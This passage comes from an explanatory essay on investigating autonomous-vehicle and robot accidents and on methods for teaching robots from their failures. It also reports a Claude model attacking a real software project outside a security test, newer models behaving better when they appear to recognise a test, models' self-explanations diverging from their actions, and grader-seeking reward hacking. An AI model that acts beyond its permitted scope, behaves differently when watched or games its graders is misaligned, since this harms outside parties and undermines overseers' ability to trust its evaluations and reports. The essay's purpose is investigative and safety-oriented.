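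Uber supplied data on the whole trip, and the exact software version was known. From these data, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classed her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
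| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
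| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

A recorder that took a sample every two seconds would have caught two or three of these moments and missed the pattern.

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving. When it kept a classification long enough to estimate her motion, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

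The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. When it ended, avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than the software allowed, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The changing classifications may have come from a learned component, but engineers had written the rules that threw away the history and delayed the brakes.

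The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

**Operator.** A camera inside the car showed that the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet had logged no interaction at that time, and the streaming service's records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

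In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It could check on its operators through cameras inside the cars but seldom did, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in the ten months or so to February 2018, it found through these checks that 18 operators had broken the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

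Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in its records involved hitting a pedestrian. That record was little reassurance, because it included drives with two people watching the road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light oversight of testing. It addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber. That seems right, whatever one thinks of the operator's conduct, because a company that puts operators alone in cars that nearly always drive themselves should expect some operators to stop watching the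 road.

### What would have prevented it

Each of these causes implies a claim about something that did not happen, for example that the woman would have lived if the operator had been watching. The NTSB had ways to test several of these claims.

To test the claim about the operator, police returned to the road four nights later, at the same hour. An officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle at points along the woman's path while another approached in the car. The driver could see the officer with the bicycle when the car was 637 feet (194 metres) from the point of impact. This figure is generous because the driver was going 5 mph and knew where to look. But a car travelling at 44 mph needs only about 58 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who noticed the woman at a third of the test distance could have stopped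 in time.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Nobody knew the woman's exact speed and angle, so Volvo ran 20 variations. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking steadily in a straight line, so the car would not necessarily avoid a collision as often on real streets. The results still support the NTSB's finding that switching the system off had removed a layer of protection.

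Uber ran its own simulation of the accident with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then Uber's engineers had studied this accident for six months and changed the rules that had failed. The result is good evidence that those rules mattered, but only weak evidence that the software would brake in time for another unusual pedestrian.

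Changing many rules together also conceals what each one contributed. Apart from the one-second delay, the old software limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its full allowed strength of 7 metres per second squared. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. A rough calculation, which ignores the slight slowing already under way, gives these results:

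| Change to the software at 1.2 seconds | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, with the old limit on build-up | 35 mph |
| Brake at once, with Uber's later limit of 20 metres per second cubed | 23 mph |

Removing only the delay would have achieved little because, as with Rose's bracelet, there were two restrictions and each hid the effect of the other.

### A child in Santa Monica

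In January 2026, Waymo used a counterfactual claim to defend itself after one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The accident happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, after the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road from behind a stopped SUV. She reported minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

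"The same situation" presumably means that the imagined driver also approaches at 17 mph, so the comparison covers reactions and braking but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, raises that question in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation. It notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and asks whether the car showed appropriate caution.

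The effect of approach speed is easy to estimate. Let v be the approach speed, r the driver's reaction time, a the deceleration and d the distance to the child when she comes into view. The car covers vr before it begins to brake, leaving d − vr for braking, so

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vr)).

If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If vr is larger than d, the car hits her before the driver brakes at all. Suppose that r is one second and a is 7 metres per second squared. For a driver to go from 17 mph to 14 mph, as in Waymo's model, d must then be about 8.9 metres. Keeping that distance and that driver, and changing only the approach speed, gives:

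| Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | About 8 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 25 mph |

These values of r and a are illustrative and do not come from Waymo's model. With a reaction time of half a second, a driver approaching at 15 mph hits the child at about 10 mph, and one approaching at 13 mph hits her at about 4 mph. The table also assumes a fixed distance to the child, whereas a slower car would have been further back when she ran out. Still, a 2 mph difference in approach speed changes the impact speed by several miles per hour, so the comparison depends heavily on which human driver is chosen. A parent who knew the school and drove slowly past the queue might not have hit her at all, while a driver at the 25 mph limit would have hit her much harder than the Waymo did. An academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal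 Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* made the point about faster drivers, saying that Waymos keep to the speed limit while many people in school zones do not.

The speed limit was in dispute. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, because it had just left a 15-mph zone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, placed the impact in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of the 15-mph zone. A car accelerating gently goes from 15 to 17 mph in about 4 metres, so it could have obeyed both limits and still been doing 17 when the girl appeared. The car's speed log would show whether it had. The NTSB had not yet determined a cause.

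Waymo's claim may well be correct. Cutting the speed from 17 to under 6 mph almost certainly spared the girl a worse injury. But an investigator would want the comparison rerun at a range of approach speeds, much as Volvo varied the pedestrian's walk.

### Running the agent again

Investigators can reconstruct a road in simulation, as Volvo and Uber did. With a learned agent, they can also put the same policy back into the same situation and change one factor, a method known as replay. If Starship kept the Tallinn robot's camera images and the version of the model it was running, engineers could test the company's suspicions about the billboard and the darkness. They would feed the images to the model again, first unchanged and then with the billboard darkened. If the robot's decision changes from "go" to "wait", the billboard mattered. If it doesn't, they can restore the billboard and brighten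 the sky to test the darkness.

Investigators first replay the accident with nothing changed, to check that the record is complete. If the model does not repeat its mistake on the original inputs, something is missing from the record, perhaps the seed or a sensor reading, and any further replays would be of a different event.

Recorded inputs are valid only up to the first changed action. If the robot waits where it originally went ahead, its camera would have seen a different street, so investigators need a simulator to supply the later inputs. This again raises doubts about whether the simulator resembles the real street.

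When the policy chooses partly at random, one run with each setting proves little, so investigators have to compare how often the agent misbehaves over many runs. Suppose an agent misbehaves in about half of its runs. With 20 runs under each of two conditions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about plus or minus 31 percentage points. With 200 runs each, it falls to about 10 points. Replaying a software agent takes few enough resources to make this many runs practical.

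The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, used replay to investigate an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026 it was testing the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project outside the test. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test, and its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. As in Tempe, the choices of the people who set up the test partly explain what happened, since a model without internet access could not have reached an outside project.

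The institute published its findings in October 2026 as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. To test whether the model had attacked because it mistakenly thought the target was part of the exercise, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. This is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model may not have believed what it was told.

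The institute also ran newer Claude models through the scenario. They attacked less often, but their output more often described the scenario as a test. They may have learned not to attack outsiders, or they may have behaved better because the scenario looked like a test, in which case the lower rate might not carry over to real use. To separate these explanations, an investigator would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

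### Why not just ask the agent?

A language model's answers to questions about its own conduct can be a poor guide to what it does. When the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 separately about attacking the target, the model often answered that this would be harmful, but it still attacked in the replays.

A model's explanation of its action is also an output of the network. Training rewards explanations that people or graders find convincing, but this does not ensure that they describe the computation that produced the action. A model that has learned to aim for whatever its grader rewards, as later versions of o3 increasingly did, may be especially likely to give an explanation that would score well.

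Robots have a simpler version of the problem. The ethical black box has a field for the reason behind each decision. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), which Winfield wrote while building the recorder, gives the example of a robot that turns left to "avoid obstacle right". If an engineer wrote a rule that turns the robot left whenever its right-hand sensor detects something, that reason is accurate because the detection triggered the turn. A neural network that maps images to steering angles contains no such rule, so any reason in that field has to come from additional software that guesses at the cause.

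People's accounts of themselves are unreliable too, as the Tempe operator's interview showed, but investigators still use them as leads and check them against other evidence. An agent's account can be useful in the same way, and replay makes it unusually easy to check. If a delivery robot reports that it waited because the light was red, an engineer can turn the light green in the recorded scene and leave the passing cars unchanged. If the robot still waits, its explanation was wrong, and it has probably learned to respond to the traffic instead of the light.

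## Teaching a robot from its failures

Suppose a replay shows that a delivery robot responds to traffic but ignores the light. The robot will keep crossing on red until its engineers store the lesson somewhere that affects what it does. They can train the network further, which changes its weights, the adjustable values that turn a camera image into an action, so that the same image produces a different action. Or they can leave the network as it is and add an explicit memory that the robot consults as it works, such as a written note, a map of dangerous spots or a piece of program code.

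Changing the weights takes hours of training and can alter the robot's behaviour in any situation. A note takes effect as soon as the robot reads it, but it does nothing when the robot fails to look it up.

Most robotics researchers call any unsuccessful attempt a failure, whether or not it breaks a safety requirement. They count it as a failure when a robot arm drops a grape, but not when the arm scratches the table while completing its task. Anyone concerned with harm therefore needs to read their results carefully.

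### Why trained agents forget disasters

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid a disaster and then forget how, because it no longer has recent disasters to learn from. Many such agents use Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The network trains on a store of recent experience, in which new steps replace the oldest ones. If the store holds the latest million steps, it contains about 1,000 collisions while the robot collides once every 1,000 steps, but only about one after the rate falls to one in a million. Training keeps adjusting the network to fit the other 999,999 steps, and because all the estimates share the same weights, the estimates for dangerous actions drift. Eventually the estimate for one of those actions becomes too high, the robot takes that action and collides, and it has to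 learn to avoid collisions again.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, proposed adding a second network, the fear model, which learns to recognise states within a few steps of a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the software saves the few states that led up to it in a danger store. It saves states from uneventful stretches in a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each store, so collisions from early in training still influence it much later.

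The fear model's output lowers the target that the main network learns. In ordinary Q-learning, when the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

With intrinsic fear, the target becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. F(s′) is the fear model's estimate of the probability that the new state is close to a catastrophe, and λ sets how much that probability lowers the target. If the step ends in catastrophe, there is no future reward to add and the target is r − λ.

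Suppose the delivery robot can expect 10 points of future reward after setting off and 8 after waiting, with γ at 0.99 and no immediate reward. The ordinary targets are 9.9 and 7.9, so it sets off. If the fear model assigns a danger probability of 0.6 to the state after setting off and λ is 5, the target for setting off drops to 6.9, and the robot waits.

The penalty distorts the reward, but Lipton and colleagues bounded the resulting loss. If the best policy for the original reward enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, the penalty lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The best policy for the penalised reward must score at least as well under that reward, so it falls short of the best original reward by at most λε per step on average. This bound does not limit the number of catastrophes.

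One test problem was a hill on which the reward grew with height, up to an edge the agent could fall off. An ordinary agent kept falling no matter how long it trained, while an agent with a fear model learned to stay back from the edge. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the fear model raised the score considerably but left the rate of lost lives about the same. The method also requires the agent to experience catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them.

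### A person who blocks the action

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to remove the need for that first catastrophe. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The software substituted a safe action and penalized the agent so that it would learn not to try the blocked action again. It also recorded each situation, the agent's chosen action and the person's decision. After about four hours, the team trained a classifier on these records to imitate the person, and the classifier did the blocking for the rest of training. They tuned it to be cautious, accepting that it would block some harmless actions.

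In Pong, the team defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own defensive barriers. The scheme prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. A comparison agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them kept causing them in Pong long after it had mastered the game. The team attributed this to forgetting. The classifier avoided this problem because it stayed fixed and checked every action, even when the agent had not been in danger for a long time.

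Road Runner was harder. An agent could earn extra points by deliberately losing a life near the end of the first level and playing the level again, so the team counted deaths on that level as catastrophes. Blocking cut the death rate about fiftyfold, from roughly 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000, but not to zero. As the agent's play changed, it reached situations unlike those the person had labelled, including some in which the classifier failed to block a catastrophic action that earned points. Reinforcement learning tends to find such gaps because it makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that earn points. Limits that engineers fix outside the policy don't have this weakness, but they cover only what the engineers can specify.

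Human labour is the other obstacle. Suppose the classifier needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions, and a person takes 0.8 seconds to judge each action. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the person must watch 100,000 actions, which takes about 22 hours. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the job takes about three months without a break. So the scheme needs more human labour when catastrophes are rarer. Saunders and colleagues concluded that, as built, it would not scale to more demanding environments.

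### Learning from collisions without copying them

Failures pose a different problem for a robot that learns by imitation, because a collision contains no action worth imitating. Demonstrations mostly show successful trips, which give the policy little information about what happens close to an obstacle. Recordings of collisions supply that information, but the policy may also copy the moves that led to the collisions.

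Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained a pair of value networks, which estimate future reward, on recordings of both successes and collisions. They trained the policy only on the successes, weighting each recorded action by exp(βA), where A = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better the action is than the robot could normally expect in that state. They set β to 1, so an action one point better than normal had a weight of 2.7 and an action one point worse had a weight of 0.37. Collisions lower the value estimates around dangerous places, so the policy imitates a successful trip less if it squeezed past an obstacle.

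The team gathered 200,000 steps from a simulated wheeled robot in a cluttered room, 90% from successful trips and 10% from trips that ended in a collision. They tested the resulting policies in that room and two others.

| How the policy learned | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Value estimates, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Value estimates, collisions mixed in throughout | 80.8% | 14.8% |
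| Collisions used for the value estimates only | 85.3% | 10.9% |

The remaining trips ran out of time. The methods ranked as the idea predicts, with careless mixing worst and separation best, but the differences are small. The collision rates of 10.9% and 13.1% are consistent with 49 and 59 collisions in 450 trips. If the trips were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 4 percentage points, nearly twice the difference. Collisions made up 10% of the stored data but only 1.5% of the value networks' training examples under the new method, so some of its advantage over careless mixing may come from using less collision data. In the hardest room, the best policy still collided on a quarter of its trips.

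The team also ran the policies on a real wheeled robot and a real four-legged robot. Only the new policy got through the courses without colliding or getting stuck. The team presents these runs as plotted paths and videos and does not give collision rates.

### Rebuilding the scene of a failure

A recorded collision covers only one situation, but in *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned each failed attempt into a simulated scene where a robot could practise many variations of it. Their robot was a tabletop arm controlled by a general-purpose policy that converts camera images and a written instruction into movements.

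The cycle begins when the arm fails at a task. Software picks out the moments when the video from two cameras changes most. GPT-5.5, a language model that can interpret images, then identifies the earliest visible error and the conditions that led to it, such as an object's position or the lighting. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator from a phone video of the workspace, which a person records once, and scans of the objects taken by a camera on the arm's wrist.

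The system then checks the diagnosis by running the old policy in the rebuilt scene. If the policy succeeds more than 70% of the time, the scene evidently doesn't reproduce the problem, and the system starts again from the video. After three failed checks, it stops relying on a diagnosis and varies the scene broadly.

If the scene passes, the system makes many versions of it, mainly varying the conditions diagnosed as causes of the failure. It adapts recordings of the arm's earlier successes to these scenes and keeps the adaptations that succeed. For a task that involved putting a block in a drawer, it generated 620 attempts, of which 421 succeeded and 380 went into the training set. The policy learns to imitate these along with the original human demonstrations, then practises by reinforcement learning in 256 simulated scenes at once. The policy then runs on the real arm again, and any new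 failures start another cycle. The first cycle takes about an hour of preparation and 10 to 14 hours of training.

The team tested four tasks: putting fruit in a basket, placing a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls, and putting a block in a drawer and closing it. Each percentage below comes from 80 trials on the real arm.

| Method | Familiar conditions | Conditions that had caused failures |
|---|---|---|
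| Original policy | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| An hour of new human demonstrations for each task | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| Simulated practice with broad variation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| F4R | 93.8% | 90.0% |

Under familiar conditions, F4R succeeded 75 times, about the same as the 73 successes after new human demonstrations. Under the conditions that had caused failures, F4R succeeded 72 times, compared with 57 after new demonstrations. The method with broad variation succeeded 62 times under those conditions, with the same simulator and amount of practice but no diagnosis of the failures. F4R's ten additional successes therefore appear to come from knowing what had gone wrong.

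That benefit varied by task. When the drawer stood at an unfamiliar angle, the original policy failed all 20 trials, apparently because it had learned a movement that suited one orientation. F4R succeeded in 17 trials, but training with broad variation succeeded in 16, so almost any simulated practice would have worked about as well for the drawer. Most of the overall improvement came from imitating the corrected examples. Without them, reinforcement learning raised success under the difficult conditions only from 26.3% to 32.5%, because the arm rarely succeeded by chance and so had few successes to learn from.

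### Lessons stored as a list of dangers

Some lessons are simple enough for a robot to store without retraining. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) gave mobile robots a "danger library" that recorded which objects had disturbed them and how strongly.

The robot first makes a run in a quiet space to measure its normal tracking error, the distance between where it planned to be and where it is. If the error later exceeds a threshold, the software saves the camera images and the robot's positions and writes a short description of the drift. It sends these to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, and asks which visible object could have caused the drift. The software then finds that object on the robot's three-dimensional map and fits a formula to the disturbance around it:

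f(x) = A Σ exp(−½D(x, cⱼ)) + b.

Here f(x) is the expected tracking error at position x. The map divides the object into small cubes with centres cⱼ, and the sum runs over all of them. D is the squared distance from x to a cube, scaled by how far the disturbance reaches sideways and vertically. A is the strength of the disturbance, and b is a background level. There are so few unknowns that a single encounter with a fan can supply enough measurements to estimate them. The library stores the estimates with a numerical description of the object's appearance. When the cameras detect something similar, the path planner adds a penalty for going near it.

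The team tested this with a simulated drone in a warehouse, where fans, vents and windows blew it off course.

| How the drone dealt with disturbances | Flights survived |
|---|---|
| Avoided solid obstacles only | 40.9% |
| Had a model guess the hazards in advance | 59.1% |
| Learned hazards from experience and kept 2.5 metres away | 72.7% |
| Learned hazards from experience and modelled their reach | 81.8% |

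These percentages match 9, 13, 16 and 18 survivals in 22 flights, although the team reports 25 trials. The rise from 9 to 18 is hard to attribute to chance, but the last step from 16 to 18 could easily be luck.

The answers were also more useful when the software queried the model about causes only after a disturbance. A model that checked for hazards every four seconds listed 30 to 40 of them in a 40-second flight that had only one real cause of disturbance. When the software waited for a disturbance, about 86% of the best model's suggestions were correct.

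On a real wheeled robot, the disturbance came from its own navigation system. Plain bedsheets in a corridor gave the cameras no features to track, so the robot's position estimate became uncertain. With the library, the robot spent an average of 3.7 seconds per run in this state, compared with 8.3 seconds without it. The runs varied widely. The averages include only successful runs, so they don't show whether the robot crashed less.

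### Lessons stored as advice or code

Many mistakes can't be linked to a particular object. *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a text document called a playbook as its memory. One language-model agent divides a task into steps, and a second carries out each step by choosing points and gripper positions on camera images. Ordinary software plans the motion. Both agents read the playbook, and between rounds of practice another model reads the first agent's records and edits the playbook. The network's weights and the motion software don't change.

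| What went wrong | Change to the playbook |
|---|---|
| The agent lost track of which objects it still had to move | Make a checklist of objects, numbers and order |
| A rule against tilting the gripper ruled out a necessary position | Delete the rule |
| The agent confused directions on the screen with the robot's own | Define left, right, front and back from the robot's position |
| The agent repeated grasps that the software had rejected | Find the reason before trying again |
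| The agent missed cubes left in the original stack | Check the original stack before finishing |

Over three revisions, the number of successes on 40 simulated tasks rose from 19 to 20, then to 22, and then stayed at 22. The gain of three could be chance, and it was measured on the same tasks that the lessons came from.

The results on a real arm look better. After repeated attempts and edits, the arm learned to put a cube in a tray. With the playbook from that task, it stacked one cube on another on its first attempt and pressed a button on its second. The team froze the playbook after the first success at each task, and the arm then succeeded in all 25 trials of each. That still allows a true failure rate of up to 11% per task. Lee and colleagues compared their system with two retrained policies but not with the same system using an empty playbook, so it is unclear how much the playbook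 contributed.

A memory can also consist of programs. Huang and colleagues connected coding agents to robots, and one agent began checking for clear space after hitting a cabinet. These agents keep notes during a session and a library of programs between sessions. They save a program to the library only after it has completed its task without help, along with a record of the successful run and the conditions the program needs. Later programs can call the saved program.

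Two other incidents led to new rules. A robot that lifted a bucket while squatting overloaded its wrist and stopped. The operator told the agent to stand the robot up first, and the agent saved the advice. Another robot's elbow hit a camera while its arm was in an unusual posture. From then on, the agent used only natural postures and kept the arm away from the cameras. It later declined to pick up a banana because the robot's forearm would have passed about a centimetre from the same camera, and it asked the operator to move the banana. Here a lesson from one accident carried over to a new situation, but this is a single anecdote.

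The results measure task success. On 11 simulated tasks with robotic hands, programs developed in two practice episodes succeeded 31.9% of the time on average, and those developed in 32 succeeded 96.7% of the time. In another test, with objects moved to unfamiliar places, programs that had never practised with the new layouts succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the best trained policy. Up to five more practice episodes per task raised the programs' success rate to 84.4%. An individual session can still produce a poor program. On one of the hand tasks, a session with 8 practice episodes produced a program that always worked, while a separate session with 16 produced one that worked 55% of the time.

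### When the diagnosis is wrong

A robot that learns from a mistaken explanation may repeat the accident, and its engineers may believe they have fixed the problem. To measure how often this could happen, Yu and colleagues labelled 80 unsuccessful attempts by hand. The diagnostic system identified both the failed step and its cause in 69 of them on the first try and in five more on the second. Four of the six remaining errors involved small shifts in camera viewpoint, and two involved changes in lighting. These errors are discouraging for cases like Tallinn, where the company suspected that darkness and a lit billboard were to blame.

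The best model named the right cause for only 65% of the cases in a public collection of robot failures, with no adaptation to the new material. In two errors that the team examined, it picked a conspicuous later event instead of the mistake that had led to it, as accident investigators may also do.

F4R's check in the rebuilt scene catches some of these mistakes. If the system wrongly attributes a failure to the lighting and recreates only the lighting, the old policy should do well there and the system will reject the diagnosis. But the old policy can also fail in the rebuilt scene because the simulator is harder than reality. In the team's comparison, one policy hung a cup on a rack in 80% of real trials but only 20% of simulated ones. With a task like that, almost any diagnosis would pass, though the cup rack was not among the four tasks the team used for retraining. A stricter check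 would also return the suspected condition to normal and confirm that the policy recovers, as in a replay.

When a lesson is trained into the weights, a wrong diagnosis mostly wastes practice, because the robot rehearses the wrong variations and the original fault remains. A wrong diagnosis stored in a memory can keep misdirecting the robot. If the danger library lists a shelf as the cause of wind that came from a fan, the drone will avoid shelves and go on flying past fans. Ravie and colleagues acknowledge that their system is brittle in cluttered scenes because it queries the model only once per disturbance, and that it depends on the cause being visible. Their instructions do allow the model to label the cause unclear, and an engineer who finds a wrong entry can delete it, whereas undoing a mistaken lesson in the weights usually means retraining the network or going back to an earlier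 version.

### Lessons that are too narrow or too broad

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't determine how broadly a robot should apply the lesson. If the Tallinn robot learned only to be careful at that junction after dark, it might repeat the mistake at another junction with a billboard, but if it learned to wait whenever it detected a bright sign, it might be unable to cross the city centre.

When a robot is retrained, the practice scenes determine which situations the lesson is meant to cover. Yu and colleagues list too narrow a set of scenes as one of F4R's limitations. When they tested the fruit task under four kinds of change, the retrained policy succeeded every time with new layouts and new backgrounds, 90% of the time with different lighting and 70% of the time with distracting objects on the table. The 70% is a large improvement on 25%, but it shows that practice aimed at a problem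 may only partly solve it. Engineers also have to test which situations the retrained policy can handle, because this is hard to predict from the practice scenes.

When a robot stores lessons in a memory, how widely each lesson applies depends on how the robot matches entries to new situations. The danger library matches objects by appearance, so it may miss a fan of an unfamiliar design, and it will probably match a switched-off fan, which the drone will then avoid unnecessarily. Avoiding suspected hazards can also block a robot's route. In the corridor experiment, the team left out a method that kept a fixed distance from suspected hazards, because distances of 0.75 to 2.5 metres made a 2.5-metre corridor impassable for a robot 40 centimetres wide.

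Rules written in words have a similar problem. "Use only natural postures" would have prevented the collision with the camera, but it also forbids unusual postures that would be harmless and perhaps necessary, and it leaves the agent to decide what counts as natural. The rule about clear space is more precise, because the program can calculate the floor area that the robot's base will sweep, but it doesn't prevent the robot from swinging an arm into the cabinet.

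### Whether older skills survive

Retraining on a few failures can damage skills that depended on the same weights. F4R protects these skills mainly by continuing to train on the original demonstrations alongside the new material. When the team removed the original demonstrations, success dropped from 93.8% to 85.0% under familiar conditions, but only from 90.0% to 86.3% under the difficult conditions. So the old demonstrations seem to help mainly by protecting old skills, much as the danger store does in the intrinsic fear method.

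In a separate experiment on two tasks, the robot's success rate at placing the cup fell from 60% to 50% after the first cycle, then rose to 90% after the second. If the team used its usual 20 trials, the fall represents only two more failures and may be due to chance. Still, an operator who had released the first update to a fleet could have made its robots slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by training once, on a fixed collection of successes and collisions. However, every new lesson then requires training on the whole collection again.

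Adding a note to a memory leaves the network and the older notes unchanged, but the notes can interfere with one another. With the last revision of the RobotUse playbook, successes rose from 15 to 16 out of 21 on simple tasks and fell from 6 to 4 out of 13 on moderately difficult ones. These numbers are too small to prove that the new advice interfered with the old. However, the average amount of text that the main agent read at each step grew by more than half over the three revisions, so the agent had to pick out each piece of advice from more text.

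Programs are easier to protect because a library can keep the old version. When an operator changed a cube-finding task by replacing the cube with a wedge, the coding agent kept 20 of the program's 41 functions unchanged, including those that tracked the cups. If the new version had been worse, the agent could have gone back to the old one. A stored program can still become outdated, for instance when somebody moves a camera whose position it assumes.

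### What a person can inspect

F4R keeps a record of its diagnosis, the frames that supported it and the practice scenes. A reviewer can use these records to check what the engineers tried to teach the policy. Only tests can show what the policy learned, because nobody can read that from the network's weights.

A playbook is much easier to review. Lee and colleagues keep every version and record which one each episode used, so an investigator could find exactly what advice an agent had at the time of an accident. A reviewer can also question individual edits. One edit in the table deleted a rule against tilting the gripper because the rule had prevented a grasp. That was sensible in a simulated task with toys and boxes, but if someone had written the rule to keep cups of hot coffee upright, the same edit would have removed a safety precaution to complete more tasks. Safety declined in a similar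 way in the earlier experiments with note-taking agents.

Readable advice is still weaker evidence than it seems, because a language model may not follow it. When the UK AI Security Institute told Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real person, the model attacked just as often. Program code is more dependable because a computer runs a clearance check whenever the program reaches it, but code can be long. Two of the programs that Huang and colleagues describe had more than 1,200 lines each, although the agent changed only about 25 lines when it adapted them to a new task. Someone could review 25 lines before every release if they already understood the rest.

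### More success is not the same as less harm

Few of these studies measured harm. Saunders and colleagues counted catastrophes in video games. Wang and colleagues counted collisions and found a reduction within the margin of error. The clearest result is for the simulated drone, which crashed on 4 of 22 flights with the danger library and on 13 without it, though only the drone was at risk. Yu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report only whether the robot completed its task. Huang and colleagues describe individual accidents and the rules that followed, but don't report how often the robots hit things before and after the rules were added.

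A robot that completes more tasks can do less harm, for example by placing a cup on its coaster instead of dropping it. But the reinforcement learning in F4R rewards only task completion and doesn't penalize damage along the way. The human demonstrations may discourage careless movements, but nobody measured whether they do.

A higher success rate also changes how people use a robot. Suppose an arm damages something in one of every 1,000 attempts, and retraining raises its success rate from 26% to 90% without changing that damage rate. An owner who gave it 20 tasks a day might now give it 200, and would then expect an incident every five days instead of every 50. The owner would probably also watch it less closely, as happened in Uber's test cars.

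Showing that the lesson reduced harm would require counting collisions, excessive forces and broken objects over many trials, under the same conditions before and after the lesson. Even if none of F4R's 80 trials under the difficult conditions had involved damage, the true damage rate could still have been as high as 3.7% per attempt.

A robot's training method can reduce harm even if the finished policy is no safer. An arm that practises in 256 simulated scenes can drop thousands of cups without breaking any real ones. Yu and colleagues expect their method to reduce risky attempts on the real arm, which seems likely, but they did not measure the reduction.

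## Checking that a correction has worked

In November 2025 Waymo updated its driverless taxis because some had been driving past stopped school buses. Within weeks more of them did the same, and a year later the federal regulator, NHTSA, was still asking whether the update had worked.

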